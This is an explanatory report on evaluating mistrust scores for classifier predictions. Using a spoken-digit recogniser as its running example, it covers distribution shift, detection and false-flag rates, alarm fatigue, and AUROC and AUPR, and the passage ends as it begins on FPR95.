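# Evaluating trust scores on two sides: flagging distribution shift while leaving sound predictions trusted

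## Trust scores, thresholds and distribution shift

A trust score is a number that indicates how much to rely on a machine-learning model's prediction. A system uses the score to decide which predictions to act on automatically and which to pass to a person or a slower procedure. Much recent work instead uses a mistrust score, which is higher for predictions that deserve less reliance. Either score has to flag the inputs on which the model fails without flagging those it handles well.

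Accuracy is an average, so it doesn't show which individual predictions to trust. In *ShiftGuard*, Gogulapati (2026) trained an image classifier that was right on 92.92% of 10,000 test images, but the percentage doesn't show which 708 it got wrong. The figure also holds only for images like those in the test set, and a model in use will eventually be given different ones.

### From a recording to class probabilities

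In *An Explainable and Actionable Mistrust Scoring Framework for Model Monitoring*, Bhaskhar, Rubin and Lee-Messer (2022) tested their method, TRUST-LAPSE, on a neural network that recognises spoken digits. The network receives a short recording and outputs one of ten classes, "zero" to "nine".

The computation has two stages. An encoder $h$ first converts the recording $x$ into a list of numbers $h(x)$, typically several hundred of them. This list is the embedding; other papers speak of features or of a latent representation. Training adjusts the encoder so that recordings of the same digit tend to land close together and recordings of different digits land apart. A final layer then computes ten numbers from the embedding, one per digit, as $z = W h(x) + b$, where training has also set the weights $W$ and the offsets $b$. These ten numbers are the logits. The softmax function turns them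 into positive values that sum to one:

$$p_k(x) = \frac{\exp(z_k)}{\sum_j \exp(z_j)}$$

The prediction is the class with the largest $p_k$, and people usually read that largest value as the classifier's confidence.

### In-distribution data and two kinds of shift

Data are in-distribution when they come from the same distribution as the training data. In practice, they are nearly always the held-out test split of the training dataset, such as spoken digits from the same collection effort that were not used in training.

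Now somebody replaces the microphone with one that adds hiss and cuts the high frequencies. A spoken "seven" produces a different waveform, but it is still a "seven". This is covariate shift, a change in how inputs look or sound that leaves the right label among the trained classes. In *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023) define it formally as a change in the distribution of inputs, $P(x)$, from training, while the distribution of labels given an input, $P(y \mid x)$, stays the same. The definition guarantees only that the right answer is among the ten trained classes, and the recogniser may well miss it if the microphone is bad enough.

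Suppose instead that the old microphone is still in use and a speaker says "left". No digit is the correct label for that recording, so the recogniser will be wrong whatever it outputs. This is semantic shift, a change that brings in classes the model was never trained on. If most speakers suddenly say "zero", the proportions of the known classes change, but this is not semantic shift because every recording still has a correct label.

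The two kinds of shift are harder to separate in the data than in their definitions. Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2021) note in their survey, *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection*, that new classes bring new inputs with them, and "left" is an unfamiliar sound as well as an unfamiliar word. A score that responds to any unfamiliar sound may therefore react to both the word and the microphone. Researchers have mostly kept the two kinds apart by using them for different purposes. According to the same survey, they usually use covariate shift to test whether a model generalises, while most detection methods aim to catch semantic shift.

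### Why a classifier can be confidently wrong

The classifier can give one label a high probability for "left" even though all ten labels are wrong. Softmax has no output for "none of these", and the ten probabilities must sum to one. They are sometimes all close to 10%, which would hint that no label fits, but the exponential function magnifies small differences between logits. If one logit is 2 and the other nine are 0, the top class gets a probability of 45%; raising that logit to 5 gives 94%. Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, fed random noise to a classifier of handwritten digits and got an average top probability of 91%.

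A second cause is that the encoder is trained only to tell the known classes apart. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) describe a cat-and-dog classifier that labels an airplane with high confidence because the airplane has some feature that separates cats from dogs. They also trained an image network on only airplanes, cats and trucks, then showed it dogs. The dогs' embeddings overlapped heavily with those of the cats, since nothing in training had required the network to separate the two, and a score based on distances between embeddings told the dogs from familiar images barely better than chance. Rabinowitz, Cruz and colleagues (2025) write in *COSTARR* that existing methods for recognising unknown classes generally detect novelty by the absence of familiar features. These methods therefore miss unknown objects that have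 those features.

Most modern networks use ReLU units, which replace negative values with zero, or similar units. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) prove in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* that, under a very mild condition, a ReLU network's confidence approaches 1 as an input moves ever further in almost any fixed direction. Such a network divides the input space into finitely many regions, and within each region every logit is a linear function of the input. An input moving in a fixed direction eventually enters a region that it never leaves. From there, the gap between the largest logit and the others grows in proportion to the distance, so the largest softmax probability approaches 1. The theorem does not apply directly to images, because it requires inputs that can grow without limit and pixel values are bounded.

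Experiments at realistic distances from the training data give more encouraging results. Kang and colleagues evaluated networks on shifted versions of eight image and text datasets. As the inputs moved away from the training data, the predictions tended to drift towards a constant, often close to the best guess a model could make without looking at the input. For a recogniser trained on equal numbers of each digit, that guess is 10% per class. They attribute the drift to unfamiliar inputs producing embeddings of smaller magnitude, so that the network's fixed offsets dominate the output. They also found exceptions, including adversarial inputs, which an attacker designs to mislead the model.

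These results are more compatible than they first appear, because the tendency towards lower confidence holds across whole datasets, while individual inputs can go the other way. Valdenegro-Toro (2026), in *Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, compares a handwritten-digit network's outputs on digits with its outputs on pictures of clothing. The network labels some of the clothing with very high confidence and some of the digits with very low confidence. Confident errors on unfamiliar inputs are therefore possible but not the rule, which is roughly why scores based on output probabilities are useful but imperfect.

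### The mistrust score and the threshold

Hendrycks and Gimpel found that their classifier's top probability averaged 86% on the digits it got wrong. That figure is badly misleading if read as the chance that a prediction is correct. But correctly classified digits tended to score higher still, so ranking inputs by top probability gave useful information about which predictions were right.

A mistrust score needs only that order. It is a function $s(x)$ that assigns each input a number, higher when the model's prediction on that input deserves less reliance. The operator picks a threshold $\tau$ and applies one rule:

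$$\text{if } s(x) \le \tau, \text{ output the prediction; otherwise flag the input or abstain.}$$

Flagging a prediction means withholding it or escalating it, for instance to a human listener who hears the recording and types the digit. A higher $\tau$ sends less work to the listener but lets more bad predictions through. With one minus the top probability as the score and a threshold of 0.2, the system outputs the 94% prediction from the softmax example above and sends the 45% prediction to the listener.

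Papers differ on whether a high score indicates trust or mistrust. Gogulapati uses mistrust scores, which rise with the likelihood of error, whereas Shin and Kim (2026), in *A Canary in the Neural Mine*, use a confidence score and accept a prediction when the score is at or above the threshold. Multiplying the score and threshold by −1 and reversing the inequality converts one form into the other without changing any decisions. This report uses mistrust scores throughout, so a high score means that the prediction is flagged.

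### Four basic scores

The simplest score uses the maximum softmax probability (MSP), the largest of the class probabilities. As a mistrust score it is $1 - \max_k p_k(x)$. It needs no extra computation because the classifier already produces these probabilities, and Shin and Kim still treat it as the standard baseline for predicting a classifier's failures. They also note that MSP loses information by reducing a whole embedding to one value. In a network with 768-number embeddings, there are, at any given input, 767 independent directions in which the embedding can move slightly with almost no effect on the score.

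Predictive entropy takes all the class probabilities into account:

$$s(x) = -\sum_k p_k(x) \log p_k(x)$$

Entropy is zero when one class has all the probability and reaches its maximum, about 2.30 for ten classes, when all classes are equally probable. Suppose the recogniser gives "five" a probability of 50%. The entropy is 0.69 if "nine" has the other half and 1.79 if the other nine digits share it equally, but MSP is 50% in both cases. On real data the difference seldom matters much, and in Gogulapati's experiment the two scores were almost equally good at ranking errors above correct answers.

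Test-time dropout, also known as Monte Carlo dropout, measures how stable a prediction is. Dropout switches off a random selection of a network's units at each training step. Gal and Ghahramani (2015), in *Dropout as a Bayesian Approximation*, proposed leaving it on after training, running the same input through the network many times and recording the mean and variance of the outputs. The variance serves as the mistrust score, because a large variance means that slightly different versions of the network give different outputs for the same input. They argued mathematically that this procedure approximates Bayesian inference, which averages over many plausible models, whereas ordinary training settles on one. The repeated passes increase running time. Bhaskhar and colleagues used ten per input, which takes ten times the computation of one.

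Mahalanobis distance ignores the output probabilities and looks at where the embedding lies. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, compute the mean embedding $\mu_c$ of the training examples in each class $c$, along with one covariance matrix $\Sigma$ that describes how embeddings scatter around their class means. The score is the distance to the nearest mean, measured in units of that scatter:

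$$s(x) = \min_c \, (h(x) - \mu_c)^{\top} \, \Sigma^{-1} \, (h(x) - \mu_c)$$

This is the squared distance, which ranks inputs in the same order as the distance itself. Lee and colleagues put a minus sign in front because theirs is a confidence score. Because of the matrix $\Sigma^{-1}$, a displacement adds more to the score in directions where the embeddings vary less. Suppose the embeddings vary independently along two axes, with standard deviations of 10 and 1. A displacement of 5 along the first axis is not unusual and adds 0.25 to the score, while the same displacement along the second adds 25. A recording of "left" that the recogniser classifies as "five" with 99% probability can still score high if its embedding is far from all ten digit means. If the embedding lands among the fives, as the dogs' did among the cats, this score can't distinguish it from a real "five".

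### From the reject option to mistrust

The idea of letting a classifier decline to predict is much older than deep learning. Gogulapati traces it to C. K. Chow's work on pattern recognition, which described the trade-off between a system's errors and the inputs it rejects. In 2016, Hendrycks and Gimpel studied two problems together for neural networks, detecting which held-out test examples a classifier will get wrong and detecting which examples come from a different distribution than the training data. They tried the same MSP baseline on both, across images, text and speech. For the spoken-digit recogniser, the first problem is to detect a mumbled "nine" that it hears as "five", and the second is to detect a word such as "left", which isn't a digit.

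Failure prediction and out-of-distribution detection were once evaluated together, but they grew into separate fields with their own benchmarks and methods. Some researchers now argue for evaluating them jointly again, including Li, Sha and colleagues (2026) in *From Misclassifications to Outliers*.

The name "trust score" comes from *To Trust Or Not To Trust A Classifier* (Jiang, Kim and colleagues, 2018). The method first discards the outlying training examples of each class. A new input's trust score is then its distance to the nearest other class divided by its distance to the predicted class. If the recogniser outputs "five" for a recording at distance 2 from the fives and 6 from the nines, the score is 3. If those distances are swapped, the score is one third, a warning that the recording is closer to the nines than to the predicted class. Because the score is a ratio, doubling both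 distances leaves it unchanged, so it shows which class an input resembles more but gives little information about whether the input closely resembles any class. Jiang and colleagues found that the score identified correct predictions better than the classifiers' own confidence did when the embeddings had a low or moderate number of dimensions, but that high-dimensional embeddings were harder. They suggested using it to hand decisions to human operators and to watch for distribution shift after deployment.

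Bhaskhar and colleagues took up that second use in 2022 with a "mistrust" score, where a high value is the warning. "Trust" has meanwhile acquired other meanings. *TrustMix* (Ziomek, Osborne and Teh, 2026) uses it for a weight between 0 and 1 that blends the model's prediction with a cautious fallback. The weight shrinks as the Mahalanobis distance grows, which makes the output less committed without flagging anything.

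## The two requirements, and the useless detectors that meet only one

Any mistrust score will catch every wrong prediction if the threshold is low enough to flag every input, and will avoid every false flag if the threshold is high enough to flag nothing. A score is useful only if some threshold in between catches most of the wrong predictions and leaves most of the sound ones unflagged. To show whether such a threshold exists, a test has to measure both how many wrong predictions the score catches and how many sound ones it flags.

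Bhaskhar and colleagues set two requirements. A mistrust score must be high under a large distribution shift, such as corrupted recordings or words the model never learnt, and low on new data from a distribution it has learnt. When they describe their experiments, they widen the second requirement to all inputs that the model "has generalized well to". Under the wider version, if the digit recogniser still identifies "seven" correctly through the hissing microphone, its prediction should get a low mistrust score.

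Lust and Condurache (2020), in *A Survey on Assessing the Generalization Envelope of Deep Neural Networks*, describe a similar task, which is to decide whether an input lies inside a network's generalisation area, the region of inputs that the network handles correctly. Familiar inputs that the network gets wrong fall outside this area, whereas the first requirement of Bhaskhar and colleagues mentions only large shifts. Researchers still disagree about where to draw the line, but the arithmetic is the same wherever it falls, because it only requires dividing inputs into two groups.

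### Detection rate and false-flag rate

Call an input bad if the system ought to flag it, and sound if the system ought to output the prediction. Let $B = 1$ for a bad input and $B = 0$ for a sound one, and let $A = 1$ when the system flags the input, which happens when $s(x) > \tau$. The detection rate $D$ is the share of bad inputs that the system flags, and the false-flag rate $F$ is the share of sound inputs that it flags:

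$$D = P(A = 1 \mid B = 1), \qquad F = P(A = 1 \mid B = 0)$$

The first requirement is that $D$ be close to 1, and the second is that $F$ be close to 0. In medical papers, $D$ is the sensitivity and $1 - F$ is the specificity. Machine-learning papers usually use the terms true-positive rate for $D$ and false-positive rate for $F$. Because each rate has its own denominator, adding more sound recordings of the same kind to a test set changes neither rate, although it can greatly change many other figures.

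A constant detector gives every input the same output. If it flags everything, it has a perfect detection rate and the worst possible false-flag rate, so $(D, F) = (1, 1)$. If it flags nothing, the pair is $(0, 0)$, which meets the second requirement perfectly but fails the first completely. A rule that flags each input at random with probability $q$ gets $(q, q)$, so setting $q$ to 0.95 gives a detection rate of 95% without using the recordings at all.

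The two rates are equal for every such rule. If the decision to flag ignores the input, it is statistically independent of whether the input is bad, so

$$P(A = 1 \mid B = 1) = P(A = 1 \mid B = 0) = P(A = 1)$$

and therefore $D - F = 0$. This difference is Youden's index, which the statistician W. J. Youden suggested in 1950 as a summary of a diagnostic test. It is 1 for a perfect detector. A negative value means that the rule flags sound inputs more often than bad ones, in which case swapping its decisions would make it useful.

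A rule can use the input and still have an index of zero. For example, flagging loud recordings is no better than flagging at random if loudness is unrelated to whether the recogniser is right. In a small test set, a useless rule can also look slightly useful by luck. If a rule flags half of all inputs at random and the test contains only 100 bad inputs, its measured detection rate has a standard error of five percentage points, so an index of 0.05 would be weak evidence that a rule is useful.

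Youden's index is zero for constant detectors, but it can't replace the pair of rates. A detector that flags 95% of bad inputs and 5% of good ones has an index of 0.90, and so does one that flags 90% of bad inputs and no good ones. The second misses twice as many bad inputs but raises no false flags. Which is better depends on how harmful each kind of error is.

### Summary figures that reward constant detectors

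Accuracy, the share of inputs that a detector treats correctly, seems to take both sides into account. If a share $p$ of inputs is bad, it equals

$$pD + (1-p)(1-F)$$

A detector that flags nothing has an accuracy of $1 - p$, where $p$ is the fraction of inputs that are bad. If one input in a hundred is bad, its accuracy is 99%. Hendrycks and Gimpel gave this as a reason not to compare detectors by accuracy, since a detector can score well by always guessing the more common group.

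The F1 score has the opposite weakness when bad inputs are common. It combines the detection rate with the share of flags that are right. In terms of true flags (TP), false flags (FP) and missed bad inputs (FN), it is

$$F_1 = \frac{2\,TP}{2\,TP + FP + FN}$$

Flagging all $n$ inputs gives $TP = pn$, $FP = (1-p)n$ and $FN = 0$, so the score is $2p/(1+p)$. This is 0.67 when half the inputs are bad and 0.95 when 90% are. The table compares three constant detectors with two informative ones.

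| Rule | Detection rate | False-flag rate | Youden's index | Accuracy if 1% are bad | F1 if 90% are bad |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flag everything | 100% | 100% | 0 | 1% | 0.95 |
| Flag nothing | 0% | 0% | 0 | 99% | 0 |
| Flag half at random | 50% | 50% | 0 | 50% | 0.64 |
| A good detector | 95% | 5% | 0.90 | 95% | 0.97 |
| A fair detector | 80% | 20% | 0.60 | 80% | 0.88 |

Flagging nothing has higher accuracy than both real detectors, while flagging everything has a higher F1 than the fair detector and comes close to the good one. Some published test sets do contain a large majority of bad inputs. When Hendrycks and Gimpel pooled all their unfamiliar images to test a handwritten-digit classifier, those images made up about 80% of the set, so flagging everything would have had an F1 of 0.89.

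The problem gets worse if someone chooses the threshold to maximise F1. Lipton, Elkan and Naryanaswamy (2014), in *Thresholding Classifiers to Maximize F1 Score*, proved that when a classifier gives every example the same score, the choice that maximises expected F1 is to call every example positive, however rare the positives are. The proof is short. Suppose that a rule flags $c$ of the $n$ inputs at random. It can expect $pc$ true flags, and the denominator of F1 is always the number of flags plus the number of bad inputs, so

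$$E[F_1] = \frac{2pc}{c + pn}$$

This rises with every additional flag, so the best $c$ is $n$. An operator who tunes a worthless mistrust score this way will flag everything. Lipton and colleagues examined the consequences for a system that tags biomedical articles from a set of 26,853 labels. If the system has lost the features that predict a rare label, thresholds that maximise the average F1 across labels make it assign that label frequently.

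They also showed that the best threshold for F1 depends on the other inputs in the batch. An input with a 10% chance of being positive counts as positive if no other input in its batch has a higher chance. In a large batch where every other input has a 50% chance, the threshold rises to about one third, so the same input counts as negative. For a mistrust score, this would mean flagging or trusting a recording partly because of the other recordings in its batch.

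### When bad inputs are rare

Even a detector with two good rates can produce mostly false flags. Suppose the digit recogniser receives 10,000 recordings, of which 100 are bad, and its detector has a detection rate of 95% and a false-flag rate of 5%. The detector flags 95 of the bad recordings and 495 of the 9,900 sound ones. The listener therefore has 590 recordings to check, of which 95, or about 16%, are bad.

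The general formula for the share of flags that are right, also known as precision or positive predictive value, is

$$P(B = 1 \mid A = 1) = \frac{pD}{pD + (1-p)F}$$

If half the recordings were bad, the same detector's flags would be right 95% of the time. A balanced test set therefore makes the flags look far more reliable than the listener will find them. For half the flags to be right when only 1% of recordings are bad, the false-flag rate would have to fall from 5% to just under 1%.

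The detector is still useful. Only five of the 9,410 recordings it leaves unflagged are bad, or 0.05%, compared with 1% of all the recordings. The listener checks about 6% of the recordings and finds nearly all the bad ones, but gets five false flags for every true one.

For example, *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) evaluated hospital software that warns of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The study covered 227,091 patient encounters in four US health systems. The arithmetic is identical, although the software flags patients rather than another model's predictions. The researchers set each site's threshold so that the software flagged 60% of the patients who developed sepsis. It then falsely flagged between 4% and 17% of the other patients, and only 13–26% of flagged patients went on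 to develop sepsis.

The differences between sites show how much the base rate matters. MetroHealth in Cleveland had the lowest false-flag rate, 4%, while Oregon Health & Science University had 12%. Yet flags were right more often in Oregon, 26% of the time compared with 20%, because 6.4% of the encounters analysed there involved sepsis and only 1.8% of those in Cleveland did. The figures look even worse for someone who has to respond quickly. The software issues a new score every 15 minutes, and Wong and colleagues found that sepsis followed within four hours for only 2–4% of scores above the threshold.

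### The case for flagging everything

The argument for measuring both sides has three premises:

1. A detector is worth having only if its flags carry information about which predictions are bad.
2. The flags of a rule that ignores the input carry no such information.
3. For any detection rate, some rule that ignores the input achieves it, and the same is true of any false-flag rate.

So neither rate alone can show that a detector is worth having. The second and third premises are mathematical. The first can be disputed, because it assumes that false flags have some downside. If they had none, the best policy would be to flag everything, and nobody would need to know which predictions were bad.

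False flags always do some harm, but it may be small compared with the harm from misses. If a missed error can kill someone and a false flag wastes a minute of a technician's time, it seems reasonable to care only about misses. On that view, flagging everything is the safest rule available rather than a useless one.

Whether that is right depends on the numbers. Let a miss cost $c_m$ and a false flag cost $c_f$, and count nothing for correct decisions. The expected cost per input is then

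$$C = p(1-D)\,c_m + (1-p)F\,c_f$$

Suppose 1% of inputs are bad and each false flag carries a penalty of 1. If each miss carries a penalty of 500, the same detector's average penalty is $0.01 \times 0.05 \times 500 + 0.99 \times 0.05$, or about 0.30 per input. Flagging everything averages 0.99 and flagging nothing averages 5, so the detector is clearly the best of the three. If each miss instead carries a penalty of 5,000, the detector's average rises to about 2.55, while flagging everything still averages 0.99. The objection is then correct, because flagging everything has the lowest average penalty.

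The changeover comes at a miss cost of about 1,880. There is a lower limit too, because when a miss costs less than about 5, it is cheaper to flag nothing and live with the errors. In general, a detector beats both constant rules when

$$\frac{(1-p)F}{pD} < \frac{c_m}{c_f} < \frac{(1-p)(1-F)}{p(1-D)}$$

The left-hand side is smaller than the right-hand side exactly when $D > F$. A detector is therefore the best choice for some range of losses if its Youden's index is positive, but never if the index is zero. Random flagging doesn't help either, since its loss is a weighted average of the losses from flagging everything and flagging nothing.

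So the objection holds for some applications, but the false-flag rate still matters. Suppose two detectors both catch 95% of bad inputs, but one has a false-flag rate of 5% and the other 60%. If the loss from a miss is 1,000, the average loss per input is about 0.55 with the first detector and 1.09 with the second. The first is worth using and the second is worse than flagging everything, but the detection rate alone doesn't reveal this difference.

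The comparison at 5,000 also holds only for one threshold. If lowering the threshold raised the detection rate to 99% and the false-flag rate to 30%, the cost would fall to about 0.80, and the detector would again beat flagging everything. Whether such a threshold exists depends on how well the score separates bad inputs from sound ones, and finding that out requires measurements on both.

If no threshold does better than flagging every prediction, a person has to check every prediction, so the model should not be used unaided for that task, though it might still help as a second opinion. A developer who reports the 100% detection rate but leaves out the false-flag rate would be presenting this outcome as a success.

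The cost formula also favors flagging everything because it assumes that people catch every bad input the system sends them. Suppose that a listener who has to check all 10,000 recordings overlooks four of the 100 bad ones, while a listener with only 590 to check overlooks none. At a miss cost of 5,000, flagging everything would then cost 2.99 per input and the detector 2.55, which reverses the result. The numbers are invented, but how people respond to large volumes of false flags is worth investigating.

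### Algorithm aversion

Bhaskhar and colleagues warn that frequent false flags will lead to algorithm aversion, a reluctance to use an algorithm even when it performs better than the alternative. They didn't measure this themselves, but cite *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015), which reports five experiments with 2,367 participants in total.

In the first experiment, participants used information from business-school students' applications to predict how well the students had done. Some first made 15 practice forecasts and saw the results. Others saw the results of a statistical model's forecasts, or both sets of results, or neither. Everyone then chose whether their own forecasts or the model's would determine their pay for ten more rounds, at a dollar for each forecast within five percentiles of the truth. The model was the better choice, because human forecasts had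 15–29% more error than the model's in this task, and 90–97% more in a second task involving airline passenger numbers.

Participants who had seen the model's results were less likely to choose it. Across the five experiments, 741 people saw the model's results alongside their own or another person's, and 610 of them saw the model do better. As a group, these 741 were still among the least likely to choose the model. In the first experiment, average confidence in the model was 3.04 on a five-point scale among people who had seen no results and 2.49 among those who had seen only the model's. The human forecasts were worse, but seeing them significantly lowered confidence in human forecasts in only one of the four experiments that tested this.

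The findings about forecasts plausibly apply to flags, but the evidence is indirect. The participants saw numerical forecasts that missed by varying amounts, whereas a false flag is a warning about a prediction that turns out to be fine. People may react more strongly to flags, because a listener plays every flagged recording and so notices every false flag, but doesn't notice the misses. In the 10,000-recording example, the detector makes 500 errors, and the listener notices the 495 that are false flags.

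The more recent study *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) also found that people often reject correct advice from AI systems. It compared cadets at the US Military Academy with members of the general public on an aircraft identification task. The rate of rejecting correct advice, which the study counted as algorithm aversion, was 44.4% among the cadets and 45.1% among the public. The study was designed to compare the two groups, so these rates don't show how much of the rejection came from earlier false alarms.

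Closer evidence comes from a survey of 65 radiologists who work every day with AI software that marks suspected bleeding on head scans (Del Gaizo, Del Gaizo and Shahoumian, 2026, *Radiologist Perceptions of an AI Tool for Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection in Teleradiology*). Only 12, or 18.5%, agreed that false alerts were rare enough to be acceptable. A third felt that the time spent on false alerts outweighed the software's benefits, and fewer than a third would recommend keeping it.

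Only two of the 65 radiologists trusted the software when it contradicted their first impression, although about half trusted it when it agreed with them. An alert can prevent a mistake only when the radiologist would otherwise have missed the bleeding, and in those cases almost nobody believes it. The survey is limited because it recorded opinions rather than behaviour. The radiologists also had complaints besides false alerts, as fewer than half agreed that the software rarely missed important bleeding.

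The time that false alerts take is easier to measure. *Systematic review of commercial artificial intelligence tools for the detection and volume quantification in intracerebral hemorrhage* (2025) summarises a study in which radiologists took a median of 1 minute 14 seconds longer to read a scan that the software had falsely flagged. If each of the 495 false flags in the 10,000-input example added that much time, the total would be about ten hours.

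### Alarm fatigue in hospitals

Hospital staff have dealt with the problem for much longer than AI developers have. They call it alarm fatigue when people receive so many alarms that they stop responding properly. *Wearable Electronic Monitoring of Vital Signs in Hospitalised Adults* (2026) reviewed research on devices that track patients continuously. Of the 48 studies that looked at alerts, 30 reported mainly negative effects, 14 positive effects and four a mixture. Several linked frequent false alarms to slower or weaker responses, and in some hospitals staff had deliberately switched alarms off.

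Interviews in *Qualitative Study of Inpatient Hospital Medicine Interruptive Alerts and Clinical Decision Support* (2026) help explain why hospitals let this happen. Clinicians said they had lost trust in the alerts because too many were false, and that they overrode most of them, appropriate or not. Safety leaders, who oversaw the alerts but didn't have to answer them, worried most that an alert would fail to appear when it should. They considered this a greater danger than alerting too often, so in practice they followed the argument for flagging everything.

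People can override alerts for reasons other than fatigue. *Hospital Digital Transformation, Nursing Data Burden, and Leadership and Governance Capacity* (2026) points out that a clinician may override an alert because it repeats an earlier one or because the patient is a known exception. If 84% of flags are false, as in the worked example, someone who overrides 84% of them may be right every time. An override rate is therefore evidence of harm only if people are also dismissing true alerts.

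Bad timing, as well as false flags, can cause alert fatigue. Hospital staff interviewed for *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals* (2026) said they quickly dismissed alerts that came at a bad moment, such as when they had opened a patient's chart to do something else. They had used only fixed-rule alerts, and people may respond differently to AI alerts, perhaps by accepting them too readily. A low false-flag rate probably helps, but it won't make up for interrupting people at the wrong time.

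*Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (2026), a second study of the updated sepsis software, shows the clearest link between false flags and misses. To reduce alarm fatigue, many hospitals mute further alerts about a patient for some hours after the first one, and Wong and colleagues recommend a form of this. When the 2026 study modelled muting with data from one regional health system, the software's AUROC fell to 0.53, where 0.5 is no better than chance. Patients who eventually developed sepsis had often set off false alerts early on, which muted the later alerts that would have come when treatment was most urgent. The result may be less severe elsewhere, since this health system used a general version of the software and Wong and colleagues' four sites had each tuned theirs to local patients.

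## Measuring both sides with one score, and setting the threshold

The detection rate and the false-flag rate describe a mistrust score at a single threshold. Lowering the threshold raises both rates or leaves them unchanged, so the same score can look cautious or permissive depending on the threshold. To compare scores fairly, researchers usually report one number that summarises performance across all thresholds and another for performance at one particular threshold.

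### The ROC curve and AUROC

Suppose the digit recogniser processes ten recordings. Five are sound, with mistrust scores of 1, 2, 3, 4 and 6, and five are bad, with scores of 5, 7, 8, 9 and 10. A threshold of 6 flags four of the bad recordings and none of the sound ones. Lowering the threshold to 4 flags all five bad recordings but also the sound one that scored 6, so the detection rate rises from 80% to 100% and the false-flag rate from 0% to 20%.

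The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots these pairs for every possible threshold, with the false-flag rate on the horizontal axis and the detection rate on the vertical axis. It runs from (0, 0), where the system flags nothing, to (1, 1), where it flags everything. Rules that ignore the input lie on the diagonal between those corners. The curve for a perfect score goes straight up to the top left corner and then across.

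AUROC is the area under this curve. For the ten recordings, the curve's height is 0.8 over the first fifth of the horizontal axis and 1 over the rest, so the area is $0.2 \times 0.8 + 0.8 \times 1 = 0.96$.

Counting pairs gives the same answer. There are 25 ways to pair a bad recording with a sound one, and the bad one has the higher score in 24 of them. The only exception is the bad recording that scored 5 and the sound one that scored 6, and 24/25 is 0.96. The two methods always agree because each sound input contributes a vertical strip of equal width to the area, and the height of that strip is the share of bad inputs that score higher. With ties counted as half,

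$$\text{AUROC} = P\big(s(X_{\text{bad}}) > s(X_{\text{sound}})\big) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,P\big(s(X_{\text{bad}}) = s(X_{\text{sound}})\big)$$

A score that is the same for every input produces only ties, so its AUROC is 50%. Hendrycks and Gimpel offered a rough scale, which they called debatable: above 90% is excellent, 80–90% good, 70–80% fair, 60–70% poor, and anything lower a failure.

AUROC doesn't depend on how common bad inputs are, because it compares one input from each group. It also stays the same if a paper reverses the sign of the score and swaps the two groups.

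### Precision-recall curves

The area under the precision-recall curve (AUPR) depends on how common bad inputs are. The curve plots precision, the share of flagged inputs that are bad, against recall, another name for the detection rate. A common way to compute the area is to go down the ranking from the highest score and average the precision at each bad input. Among the ten recordings, the four with the highest scores are all bad, so precision is 1 at each. The fifth bad recording ranks sixth, where precision is 5/6, so the average is 0.97.

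If there were ten sound recordings at each of the sound scores instead of one, AUROC would still be 0.96. But catching the fifth bad recording would now also flag ten sound ones, so precision at that point would fall to 5/15 and AUPR to 0.87. An uninformative score has an AUPR roughly equal to the share of positives, here the bad recordings. That chance level would fall from 50% to 9%, so 0.87 would arguably be more impressive than the original AUPR.

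AUPR therefore means little without its chance level, and it also depends on whether sound or unsound inputs count as the positives. Hendrycks and Gimpel reported both versions. Their handwritten-digit classifier got 1.7% of its test images wrong, and its top probability separated errors from correct predictions with an AUROC of 97%. With errors as the positives, AUPR was 48%, far above the chance level of 1.7%. With correct predictions as the positives, AUPR rounded to 100%, but the chance level was 98%.

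### Equal AUROC, opposite behaviour

Two detectors can have the same AUROC but suit different situations. Detector A scores 90% of bad inputs above every sound input and the other 10% below every sound input. It might be a distance-based score that catches most unfamiliar words but misses a few whose embeddings land in the middle of a digit class. Detector B scores every bad input above 90% of sound inputs but below the other 10%. It might give high scores to all unfamiliar words, but even higher scores to digits spoken in a rare accent.

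A and B both have an AUROC of 0.90. With A, 90% of the bad inputs score higher than all the sound ones, while with B, all the bad inputs score higher than 90% of the sound ones.

| Measure | Detector A | Detector B |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Detection rate at a 5% false-flag rate | 90% | 0% |
| False-flag rate at a 95% detection rate | 100% | 10% |
| AUPR, bad inputs positive, half of inputs bad | 0.95 | 0.76 |
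| AUPR, sound inputs positive, half of inputs bad | 0.76 | 0.95 |

If the operator can tolerate false flags on only 5% of sound inputs, A catches nearly all bad inputs and B is useless. If the operator has to catch 95% of bad inputs, B does so with few false flags, while A has to flag every sound input too.

Neither A nor B is better in general. Suppose that 1% of inputs are bad and each false flag has a loss of 1. At its best threshold, A misses a tenth of the bad inputs and raises no false flags, so its average loss is 0.001 times the loss from a miss. At its best threshold, B catches every bad input but flags a tenth of the sound ones, so its average loss is 0.099. A therefore has the lower average loss when a miss has a loss below 99, and B does when it is above 99.

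Real detectors show milder versions of the same problem. *Beyond Mahalanobis-Based Scores for Textual OOD Detection* (Colombo, Gomes and colleagues, 2022) introduced TRUSTED, a detector for text classifiers. It averages a text's embeddings across all layers of the network and measures how central that average is among training texts with the same predicted class. For classifiers trained on SST2, a set of film-review sentences labelled by sentiment, its AUROC was 93.8%, which is excellent on Hendrycks and Gimpel's scale. But at the threshold that caught 95% of texts from other datasets, it also flagged 30.7% of the familiar ones. For classifiers trained to sort newsgroup posts by topic, AUROC was less than five points higher, at 98.4%, but the false-flag rate was only 8.0%.

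Colombo and colleagues also tested versions of Mahalanobis distance that combined the network's layers in different ways. Two of these had almost the same AUROC, 81.7% and 81.2%, but at the threshold that mattered their false-flag rates were 73.4% and 40.2%, respectively. All these figures are averages over hundreds of combinations of networks, training runs and datasets, and the results vary widely. For example, the 30.7% for SST2 has a standard deviation of 22.9 points.

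### Two meanings of FPR95

Papers usually report a threshold-specific figure such as FPR95, the false-positive rate when the true-positive rate is 95%. Its meaning depends on which inputs a paper calls positive.

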